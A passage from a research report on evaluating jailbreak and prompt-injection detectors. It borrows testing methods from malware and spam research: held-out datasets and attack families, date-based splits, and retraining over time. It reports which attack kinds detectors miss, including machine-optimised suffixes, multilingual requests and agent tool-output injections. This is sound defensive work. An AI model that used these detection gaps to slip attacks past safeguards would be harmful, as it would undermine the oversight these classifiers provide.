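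It is also unclear whether all these features are shortcuts. Six of the 14 on Llama depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that detected requests for a password would lose its weight when Mosscap was held out and would count as a shortcut, even though the attack consists of asking for the password. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but the feature could be detecting either that dataset's formatting or a kind of attack found nowhere else.

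Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose 2.8 points on deepset and fell 2.4 on jayavibhav. Other features carry much of the same information, so the classifier can reach similar decisions without the shortcuts. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven remedies

Fomin then tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The last column gives the change in the overall LODO result, in percentage points.

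| Remedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Give examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Use the square root of dataset size instead | −0.5 |
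| Weighting by category | Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balance attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing shortcuts (Gemma-3-27B) | Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Subspace projection gives the best clue to why they failed. The method assumes that the signs of a prompt's source can be separated from the signs of an attack. But deleting the source directions hurt performance, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The two kinds of information partly overlap, since 9.2% of the safety classifier's weight lay in the deleted directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Detection of LLMail attacks rose by 21.4 points and detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34.4, so the deletion mostly moved errors from one dataset to another.

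The weighting methods fail, probably for a simpler reason. They change how much each known dataset counts but add no information about an unknown one.

For now, holding out datasets reveals the problem but does not solve it. Earlier work on images had a similar result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven datasets under equal conditions, and none of the eight beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately and does not rule out that better settings exist, especially for adversarial training.

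Fomin lists other limits. The result depends on which datasets the tester chose. If several use similar methods, LODO understates the gap a company would see in deployment, and if the datasets don't resemble real traffic, it could understate or overstate that gap. LODO also requires training one classifier per dataset, which takes minutes per round with a linear probe but could be prohibitive with a large fine-tuned guardrail. A probe needs access to a model's activations, which users of closed models do not have.

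### Datasets and attack categories

Leaving out a dataset does not necessarily leave out a kind of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the harmful requests in HarmBench stayed in training. In an additional experiment, Fomin left out whole categories:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
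| Prompt injections hidden in data (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign text (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training on the second dataset had raised the classifier's score on harmful requests, and without it the classifier missed more than half of them. Removing the other jailbreak dataset made almost no difference, presumably because one relies on role-play and similar tricks and the other on many languages. Removing related attacks can even help. Detection of LLMail attacks rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also held out.

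Fomin prefers to hold out datasets, arguing that results differ more within a category than between categories. That is a good reason to report every dataset separately, but a weaker one for using only one kind of split, since the 71.1% figure would have badly misled a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of attack.

When detection falls on either split, the cause could be the new method or the new source, because each category has its own datasets, with their own authors and formatting. Separating the two effects requires a collection in which only the method changes.

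### Two experiments from 2024

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, built such a collection by applying 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests. They trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the jailbreak would succeed. With a random split, accuracy was above 80% on three of the five language models and at least 70% on the other two. They then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing, which suggests that what predicted success for the known methods sometimes predicted failure for the new one. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

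The requests stayed the same, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the fall. But the probes' task was harder than a safety classifier's. Every prompt was an attack, and the probes had to predict which ones would work. A classifier could recognise a prompt as a jailbreak without predicting whether it would succeed. Some results also rest on few successful attacks. On one Llama model, the best method worked on about 42 of the 300 requests (14%).

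Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, got a much better result on unseen attacks with TaskTracker, a defence against prompt injection. TaskTracker records a language model's activations after the model reads the user's task and again after it reads a retrieved document. A linear probe uses the difference to decide whether the document contained an instruction. The researchers deliberately trained the probe only on harmless inserted instructions, such as trivia questions, then tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. The AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six language models.

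This result partly supports the view that good classifiers carry over to new attacks. TaskTracker looks for any instruction in a place where there should be none, so a jailbreak is another example of what it learned to find. The clean and poisoned documents also came from the same sources, so it could not use the easiest shortcut, which is to tell them apart by source.

Fomin objects that the researchers held out attack types but trained and tested within the same datasets. This is slightly unfair, because some of the test documents and all the malicious requests came from collections that were not in the training data. Still, the researchers made every example the same way, by inserting an instruction into a passage from a question-answering dataset.

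A further test by Abdelnabi and colleagues supports Fomin's point. They ran a probe on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included much longer documents, other languages, encoded text and the output of software tools. Its AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.996 on the main test with the same language model. Retraining on data like the private collection raised it to 0.989. New kinds of attack had hardly hurt TaskTracker's performance, but a new source of data raised the share of pairs of clean and attacked examples ranked in the wrong order from 0.4% to 6.6%.

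### Guardrails that testers cannot retrain

A company that buys or downloads a guardrail usually can't retrain it with an attack family held out, but it can test the guardrail on attacks that its developers probably did not have in mind. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails designed against jailbreaks on 203 prompt injections from the deepset collection. Because the guardrails are language models, an injection might have taken control of them. None did, but the guardrails caught only some of the injections, and Wang and colleagues called their ability to filter them "modest at best".

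Part of this shortfall may arise because an injected instruction need not ask for anything harmful, so a guardrail that looks for harm may be right to let it through. That cannot be the whole explanation, because specialised detectors also performed poorly on the same collection. In Akhi's tests, the fine-tuned classifier and ProtectAI v2 each detected fewer than half of deepset's injections.

Results varied just as much among types of jailbreak. Meta's Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues sampled from those circulating online, but it let through 94% of the attacks written by an attacker model and all 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Missing the Bengali requests did little harm in practice, because Llama-3-8B, the model behind the guardrail, resisted all but 4.4% of them on its own.

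One weakness of such tests is that the tester may not know what the developers trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) checked this where the training data was public. It compared 15 prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, setting each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. The best detector on BIPIA, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

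Liu's next result complicates the argument about near-copies. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu inserted all 62 into the tool outputs of τ-bench, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Training on the exact words gave it no advantage when they appeared in a different setting. The comparison rests on only nine unseen instructions, and Liu's search would have missed paraphrases. But Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, fits the same pattern. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but it had trained on inputs in the style of an agent's tool outputs. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

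On this evidence, a test is independent only if the training data excludes both the attack strings and the kind of input that surrounds them. Leaving out a whole dataset usually removes both, but leaving out a list of known attacks removes only the strings.

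## The view that test data must be newer than training data

Holding out a family or dataset can still leave attacks in the training data that appeared after the ones in the test. This gives the classifier an advantage it wouldn't have in deployment, because attackers copy and extend each other's methods, and later families often reuse parts of earlier ones. Malware researchers therefore settled in the 2010s on the view that a fair test trains a detector on older data and tests it on newer data. Before then, security researchers had tried several versions of the family holdout.

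### Attack types kept back for the test

In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a test of intrusion detectors, programs that watch computers and networks for break-ins. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues report that they simulated a small Air Force base, with artificial users who sent email and browsed the web, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against it. Six research groups received seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, then ran their detectors on two unlabelled weeks that included new attack types.

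Lippmann and colleagues compared the detectors at ten false alarms a day. With about 66,000 normal sessions a day, that is an FPR of roughly 0.015%. They averaged the detection rates of the two best systems in each of four attack categories, and these averages ranged from 63% to 93% for old attack types. Detection of new types was below 25% for denial-of-service attacks, which disable a machine or service, and for attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. In the other two categories, the detectors caught new types about as often as old ones.

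The results depended on how closely the new attacks resembled the old. New network-scanning programs used the same protocols as earlier ones, and most scans still probed more than a hundred addresses or ports in a short time. New attacks for gaining administrator rights exploited different bugs, but many opened an interactive administrator session, which the detectors already recognised. Almost every system missed the new "mailbomb" attack, which sent one user about 10,000 identical messages within seconds. The test weeks contained only 120 attacks, so even the detection rate for a whole category was uncertain by 12 to 18 percentage points.

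The test weeks came after the training weeks, but the order mattered little. The testers chose which attacks to hold back and how often to launch each one, which made the evaluation a family holdout.

A data-mining contest reused the data the following year. The UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999) describes the task as distinguishing intrusions from normal connections. The task description on OpenML, a site that hosts datasets, lists 24 attack types in the training data and 14 more that appear only in the test data. It also mentions that some experts believe most new attacks are variants of known ones, and that the signatures of known attacks could therefore be enough to catch them.

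The simulation had a serious flaw. According to *KDD Cup 1999*, a catalogue entry by the German research group FKIE-CAD, the time-to-live value was often enough to identify attacks in the original DARPA data. This value is a counter in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. A detector that relied on it would probably have caught new attack types as easily as old ones, because the same simulation produced both.

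### DREBIN's withheld families

In *DREBIN*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) held out families of real malware. Their detector, also called DREBIN, examines an Android app without running it and lists features such as the permissions it requests, the functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A linear classifier scores the app from these features. The dataset contained 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, gathered between August 2010 and October 2012. Together, the apps had about 545,000 features. With random splits that put two thirds of the apps in training, DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at an FPR of 1%.

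For each of the 20 largest families, Arp and colleagues then trained DREBIN without any of that family's samples. They show the detection rates only in a chart, but conclude that DREBIN has difficulty detecting a family absent from its training data. When they put ten randomly chosen samples of the family back into training, average detection rose by more than 25 percent, and DREBIN detected three of the families perfectly. So few samples can help this much because members of a family are often copies of one app with slight modifications.

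In the random splits, DREBIN had trained on far more than ten samples of each of these families. The largest, FakeInstaller, had 925 samples, of which about 610 would have been in training. The smallest of the twenty had 41, of which about 27 would have been in training. The 94% is therefore very weak evidence of how DREBIN would do when a family first appears.

The family holdout came closer to that situation but didn't account for dates. When Arp and colleagues withheld a family from 2010, the training data could still include malware from 2012, including any that had borrowed the older family's code.

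### TESSERACT's three rules

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing a malware detector:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the real world.

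Earlier researchers had proposed the first rule, and Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two. The second rule keeps a detector from separating malware from benign apps by their age. Suppose a tester collects malware from 2012 and benign apps from 2015. Many of the benign apps will call functions that Android didn't have in 2012, so a detector can score well by treating those functions as a sign of safety.

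The third rule matters because malware researchers usually report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware. A low value of either lowers F1. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malware, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 90 malicious apps and 45 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 of the 1,000 are malware, it flags 810 malicious apps and only 5 benign ones. F1 rises to 0.94 even though the detector is no better, because there are fewer benign apps for it to flag by mistake. Pendlebury and colleagues set the malware share at 10%, after finding estimates for Android between 6% and 18.8%.

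They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. The detectors included DREBIN and MaMaDroid, which models how the functions in an app call one another. Every row of the table uses 10% malware in both training and testing, so the differences come from the dates.

| Test | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
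| Testing on past malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's developers had published an F1 of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. With a more realistic share of malware, the F1 under cross-validation fell to 0.83, and applying the rules on dates lowered it to 0.32.

The row for past malware shows that both detectors did much better on it than on future malware. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute this to variants of old families in the training data. If training on later malware makes earlier malware this much easier to detect, a family holdout that ignores dates will often be too easy.

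### The area under time

A detector tested over two years has a different score each month. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise these scores with the area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is a measure such as F1, f(xₖ) is its value in test period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages the values for each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. Suppose a detector's F1 over four months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The neighbouring pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, so the AUT is 2.10/3 = 0.70. A perfect detector would score 1.

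A detector with an F1 of 0.7 in every month also has an AUT of 0.70, though a company would much prefer it to one whose F1 had fallen to 0.3. A single AUT can therefore obscure a large decline. In the extended *TESSERACT* study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, using 259,230 apps in all. Cross-validation gave an F1 of 0.85, while the AUT over 48 months was 0.50. The AUT was 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three.

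The length of the test also affects which detector looks best. In the two-year study, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for DREBIN itself. Over four years, Kan and colleagues found 0.49 for the network and 0.50 for DREBIN.

Most of the early decline came from missed malware. In the first two years of the longer test, DREBIN's precision averaged 0.85 and its detection rate 0.49. An operator who looked only at the flagged apps would have seen few mistakes, even though the classifier missed about half the malware.

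One objection to testing a detector unchanged for four years is that companies update their detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues also tested DREBIN with monthly updates, labelling the 1% of new apps for which its predictions were least certain and retraining it. This took 709 labels over two years and raised the AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. A date split should therefore leave about as much time between training and testing as the company leaves between updates. In Kan and colleagues' tests, DREBIN scored 10 points lower than in cross-validation over three months and 35 points lower over four years. Some detectors decline faster. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites a study in which a detector's performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months.

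### Family names from antivirus scanners

*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) defines a malware family as variants that come from a common code base or the same builder, a program for producing malware. Researchers seldom know where a file came from, so they often rely on the names that antivirus products give to detected files. A name such as Backdoor.MSIL.DCRat combines the type of malware, the platform and the family. Arp and colleagues took their family names from one company, Kaspersky.

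Malware family names are unreliable. The same family can have several names, as with Mokes, also known as Smoke Loader. A name can also cover distinct groups, as in *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025), where FakeInstaller samples formed two separate clusters. Guldemir and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that labels from antivirus companies and human experts are often inconsistent or wrong.

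Errors in naming families can raise or lower a held-out score. If half of a family goes by another name, holding out only the first name leaves closely related attacks in training, and the score comes out too high. If one name covers two unrelated families, the tester removes both, and the score may be lower than if either were held out alone.

A date split doesn't need family names, but it does need a date and a verdict of malicious or benign for each file, and these cause problems too. Pendlebury and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. They discarded the apps in between, about 13% of the source collection, which probably made the test easier than real use. Scanner verdicts also change over time and take about a year to settle. Testers who want reliable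 labels therefore have to use data at least a year old, even though they want to know how well a detector works on the newest malware.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, point out that researchers rarely know when a piece of malware was created, so they use the date of modification or collection instead. An old file collected late then counts as new, and it can make the test easier because its relatives may already be in the training data.

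### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Guldemir and colleagues divide concept drift in malware into the arrival of new families and changes within existing ones. Their 2026 system, FARM, sorts Windows malware into families. It converts each file into a point in a space where members of a family lie close together, then draws a boundary around each cluster at the distance of its furthest member. A new file outside every boundary goes into a buffer. When enough buffered files form a cluster, FARM treats them as a new or changed family.

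FARM reached an average F1 of 0.85 on unseen families with only a few labelled examples of each, and full retraining raised this to 0.94. These scores measure how well FARM identifies the family of a file already known to be malware. A detector has to distinguish malware from benign files, which it could do without recognising the family.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test detects a change in the incoming files. They ran 400 experiments with four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining only after a detected change was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and required far fewer updates. The test doesn't need labels. One version builds a model of typical files and checks whether the ratio of outliers to typical files has changed.

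Researchers still use family holdout alongside these methods. Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, uses leave-one-family-out and reports that in an earlier study, decision-tree methods did best on held-out families but still had difficulty with spyware. Neural networks in that study were more robust to small deliberate changes to the input, so the choice of test affected which model looked best. EGAMA-RC also scores how unfamiliar a file is and can send it to a human analyst instead of classifying it.

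Some researchers create the drift themselves. Jurečková and Jureček used a program to modify malware from six families and kept only the versions that evaded a particular classifier. Their method detected the change with 92.08% accuracy. Changes made by one program to evade one classifier may differ from those malware authors make over several years.

### Splitting by date and by family

The two splits measure different things, as the collection of 600 attacks from the start of the report shows. Suppose the developer trains on the attacks from January to March, and the classifier then detects 90% of the 200 later attacks from familiar families and 30% of the 100 machine-optimised suffixes, which are new. It detects 210 of 300 attacks, or 70%. If attackers had sent only ten suffixes, it would have detected 183 of 210, or 87%, despite being no better at detecting suffixes. A company can use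 the date split to predict how many attacks will get through, provided the next quarter brings a similar mix. But the date split is a poor measure of how well the classifier handles new kinds of attack, because the result depends so much on how popular the new method is.

Leave-one-family-out measures that ability separately, and the developer gets four results instead of one. With the date split, the suffixes are the only new family, and the developer can't tell whether they are unusually hard. But some of the four rounds test a classifier that no company would ship, such as one trained without role-play, the most common family in the early data. The DREBIN experiment has the same problem, because FakeInstaller was the most widespread Android malware at the time and a developer in 2012 would very likely have had samples of it. The developer wants to know how the classifier will do on the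 next family, and an attacker choosing a new method already knows about the old ones.

The round that holds out suffixes also trains on the 200 other attacks from April to June, some of which may borrow from the suffixes or from the same sources. A developer with both dates and family labels can avoid this by training only on data from before a family first appeared and testing on that family's earliest samples. In this collection, that works only for the suffixes, because the other three families were present from the start. A longer record would allow one such test for each family that first appeared after the record began.

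Neither a date split nor a family holdout guarantees that the test attacks differ from the training attacks in ways that affect detection. In the DARPA evaluation, new attack types in some categories were no harder to detect than old ones. A date split also doesn't test the classifier against an attacker who adapts to it. Malware writers in 2015 may have adapted to the antivirus products of the day, but they weren't trying to evade the version of DREBIN that Pendlebury and colleagues retrained.

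### Dates, labels and volume for prompts

Pendlebury and colleagues expect their method to apply to other areas of security, but say that testers would need large, dated collections and a realistic estimate of how common attacks are. For attacks on language models, the first difficulty is finding dates. A prompt contains no date, whereas an Android app does, and Pendlebury and colleagues checked that date against VirusTotal's records for 25,000 apps. Some jailbreak logs record when people posted the jailbreaks, but many public datasets give only their own publication date, which may be long after the attacks first circulated.

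The rule that attacks and benign inputs should come from the same period is easy to apply to prompts, but existing collections break it badly. The Enron emails among Fomin's benign datasets date from around 2000, more than twenty years before the first chatbot jailbreaks. A classifier could learn that old business email is safe and then raise false alarms on modern email.

The rule on class ratios matters less if testers report the detection rate and the FPR at a fixed threshold, because neither depends on the proportion of attacks. F1 does depend on it, so an F1 score from a collection like Fomin's, where nearly half the prompts are attacks, would greatly overstate performance on real traffic.

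Researchers who label prompts by attack family have no agreed list of families and no shared service as established as VirusTotal. But they can often see the method in the text itself. Anyone can tell that a prompt uses role-play or base64, whereas finding out that two programs share a code base takes expert analysis.

Volume may be the largest difference. Guldemir and colleagues' 2025 paper cites an estimate of 320,000 new malware samples a day, about three times as many as all the prompts in Fomin's 18 datasets. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 samples in each test period. With 50 attacks a month, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a real decline could easily be mistaken for noise. A program can generate thousands of jailbreaks in an afternoon, but they would all have the same date and use much the same ideas. Companies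 that run chatbots are in a better position than outside researchers, because their logs can show when each attack arrived and how much ordinary traffic came with it.

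## The view that speed of recovery matters most

Evaluations that split data by date usually freeze the classifier at the end of its training period and measure how its performance declines on later data. But a company that finds new attacks in its logs has no reason to leave its classifier frozen. Spam-filtering researchers expect any filter, however good, to miss some new attacks at first, and ask how soon it starts to catch them. They replay messages in order of arrival, let the filter learn as it goes, and count its errors.

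Accounting for speed of recovery can reverse the ranking from a family holdout. Suppose the 100 machine-optimised suffixes in the earlier example arrive at ten a week for ten weeks. Classifier A catches 60% of them throughout, with no updates. Classifier B catches 30% in the first week, after which an update raises its detection rate to 95%. Over the ten weeks, A misses 40 attacks and B misses about 12, seven of them in the first week. Leave-one-family-out would favour A, because it measures only how well a classifier does before it has seen any examples from the family. Recoveries like B's are plausible, since two dozen examples or fewer considerably improved both DREBIN and Akhi's prompt-injection classifier.

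### The TREC spam track

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on shared tasks. From 2005 to 2007 it included a track for spam filters. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes the first year, when 17 organisations supplied 53 filters and the four test collections held 318,482 messages. A program showed each filter one message at a time. The filter labelled it spam or "ham" (legitimate email) and scored how much it looked like spam. The program then gave the correct label, as an ideal user would, and the filter could learn from it before the next message.

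Three of the collections each contained all the email one person had received over some period. The fourth, which was public, combined Enron emails with more recent spam. A filter could easily have separated the two by date or address, so the organisers altered the spam to look as if it had reached the same people through the same servers in the same period. Cormack found no sign that any filter had detected the forgery.

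The track reported the share of ham that a filter flagged (hm%, the FPR) and the share of spam that it missed (sm%). It also combined them into a logistic average:

lam% = logit⁻¹([logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)]/2), where logit(x) = log[x/(100% − x)]

For small error rates, this average is almost the same as the square root of the product of the two rates. The best research filter, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, flagged 0.23% of ham and missed 0.95% of spam, for an average of 0.47%. The open-source Bogofilter missed 10.47% of spam but flagged only 0.01% of ham, for a better average of 0.30%. The two filters differed mainly in their thresholds. With its threshold set to flag 0.01% of ham, the Slovenian filter would have missed 9.89% of spam.

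The organisers compared filters by the area above the ROC curve (100% minus the AUROC) because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Lower values are better.

Real users read their email in batches and report mistakes late, if at all. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a second version of the test with delayed feedback, in which the filter had to classify a batch of messages before it received any corrections. The average delay was 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of email. The 2007 test was harsher because feedback stopped for good partway through, according to NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008). It stopped after the first 10,000 of 75,419 messages in a public collection from one mail server, and after the first 20,000 of 161,975 in one person's email. The table gives the lowest area above the curve that any filter achieved in each test.

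| Test | Immediate feedback | Delayed or discontinued feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, four collections combined | 0.0295% | 0.1079% |
| 2007, public collection | 0.0055% | 0.0086% |
| 2007, one person's email | 0.0042% | 0.0568% |

Delayed feedback also changed how the filters ranked. In 2006, the filter that did best with immediate feedback scored 0.1914% with delayed feedback, well behind the leader. A developer who tested only with an ideal user, who gives feedback immediately, would have chosen the wrong filter for real users.

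Filters needed few labels if they could select which messages were labeled. In another 2007 test on the public collection, a filter could request the correct labels for only 1,000 messages. The best filters requested labels for messages that scored close to their thresholds, and the lowest area above the curve was 0.0144%.

These results support learning from feedback, but they also show that filters could go months without it and still rank nearly all messages correctly. Cormack concluded in 2006 that the new email was no harder to filter than the previous year's and that spammers "have not defeated filters". The scores also don't measure recovery directly, because they cover the whole stream. A filter that missed an entire small campaign for two days could still score very well.

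### Spam campaigns and random splits

Spammers send the same message to many people, often with small changes to each copy. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 near-identical messages spread evenly over three days. A random split with 80% of messages in training puts about 800 of them there, so the filter has trained on close copies of every test message, including any from the campaign's first hour. If the messages are instead replayed in the order they were sent, and users report spam a day late, the filter must classify the first day's 330 or so messages without having trained on any copies. A random split therefore doesn't test the filter during the period when it is most likely to fail.

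Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, measured how well filters classify email from unfamiliar sources. They trained four simple filters on each of five public datasets from 2000 to 2010, combining two ways of counting words with two learning methods, naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM). In cross-validation within each dataset, accuracy was always above 95%. When they tested the naive Bayes filter with weighted word counts on datasets it had not been trained on, its error rate ranged from 5.95% to 48.81%. The highest error rate came from training on CSDMC, a 2010 collection, and testing on Ling-Spam, which contains messages from a linguistics mailing list. With plain word counts, the error rate for the same pair was 66.92%.

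Someone choosing a method by cross-validation would also have chosen the wrong one. Among filters trained on TREC's 2007 public collection with weighted word counts, the SVM had an accuracy of 99.38% in cross-validation and naive Bayes had 96.65%. On Ling-Spam, the SVM's accuracy fell to 37.37%, mostly because it flagged three quarters of the legitimate email as spam, while naive Bayes had 94.05%.

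The age of the email explains only part of this. An SVM trained on the 2010 collection classified email in SpamAssassin, a dataset from 2002 to 2006, with 98.64% accuracy, probably because both datasets draw on public forums. Shared spam sources also helped. Filters trained on Enron-Spam, which includes spam that the programmer Bruce Guenter collected in 2004 and 2005, detected 81% to 91% of the spam in his 2010 and 2018 collections, compared with 52% to 64% for most filters trained on Ling-Spam.

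More recent filters have similar trouble. *AURA* (2026) cites a test in which the F1 score of Gmail's spam filter fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. *Meta-learner-based frameworks for interpretable email spam detection* describes a filter trained on older benchmarks that caught 89.7% of the phishing in a recent dataset but also flagged about 63% of the safe messages. The messages in that dataset were very short and contained no links, so the poor result partly reflects a different task.

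These tests give a reason to let a filter learn from its own users' email, but they don't measure how much that would help, because they all used fixed filters.

### A detector that retrains on its own labels

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, applied the replay test to jailbreaks. Their collection covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. The benign prompts are WildChat conversations with known dates. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forum and prompt-sharing site posts with known dates, which the researchers checked by hand.

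The other 3,000 are partly simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks, and archived copies show how the votes changed. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks from the site. On average, half the draws imitated novices by favouring jailbreaks with the most votes, and the rest imitated experienced users by favouring those gaining votes fastest. Each jailbreak was a reusable template, and the researchers inserted a different harmful request every time so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

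The detector is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week it labels the new prompts. The researchers add those prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, retrain the detector and use it for the following week. The table gives detection rates over the rest of the ten months.

| Training | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR |
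|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, and human labels after the first month brought no further gain. In another measurement, the detector's miss rate without retraining rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Updating the DREBIN malware detector in *TESSERACT* had required hundreds of new labels, so it is surprising that this detector could keep up without any.

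Training the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose the detector flags anything that scores above 0.5. If a new variant of a familiar jailbreak scores 0.7, the detector labels it an attack and trains on it. The next variant, which would have scored 0.4 before that training, might now score 0.6, so the detector can learn from it too. But if a completely new kind of jailbreak scores 0.1, the detector labels it benign and learns to let it through.

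Self-labelling therefore needs a good initial detector. When people labelled only the first week of prompts, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1% with weekly retraining on its own labels, and 98.0% without retraining. Retraining on correct labels would have brought it to 99.8%. To save computation, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining on only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least certain about. Even with a full month of human labels at the start, detection fell to 97.8%, again slightly below the detector that never retrained.

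The 99.7% mostly measures how well the detector handles repeated attacks. JailbreakChat supplied only 76 distinct templates for 3,000 prompts, so each appears about 39 times on average. A detector that missed the first use of every template but caught all the later ones would still detect about 97% of these prompts. The simulation also introduces each template on the day its votes peaked, when some people would already have been using it. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not change their jailbreaks in response to the detector.

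### A monitor for unfamiliar jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested how the detector handled a sudden change by running it on two kinds of machine-optimised attack absent from their collection. It flagged 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of those from AutoDAN, another program that generates jailbreaks. Retraining the detector on its own labels would have trained it to classify most of these attacks as benign.

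They therefore built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's response, and the monitor examines the prompt further only if the response is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which may be a jailbreak template.
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
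4. If the responses contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak.

If the original prompt is a long story with one harmful aim, the model may ignore each inserted request and continue the story. All ten responses would then be harmful in the same way. The monitor counts types of harm, so it would not wrongly classify the prompt as a reusable jailbreak.

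On the main collection, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did worse than the retrained detector there but much better on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had drawn a harmful response, compared with 14% and 10% for the detector. The monitor needs no training, so it doesn't become outdated the way the detector does.

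The monitor can't prevent the first successful attack, because it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer. It is useful because it finds examples for training the detector. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts review these examples, since false alarms could otherwise contaminate the training data.

### Updating from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (2024) made recovery the goal of the defence. Its benchmark gives the defender a few examples of each new jailbreak and measures how often attacks succeed after the defender updates. The method relies on proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of each example to provide enough training data. Fine-tuning a guardrail this way substantially reduced the success of attacks, including those less similar to the examples, but modestly increased refusals of benign requests.

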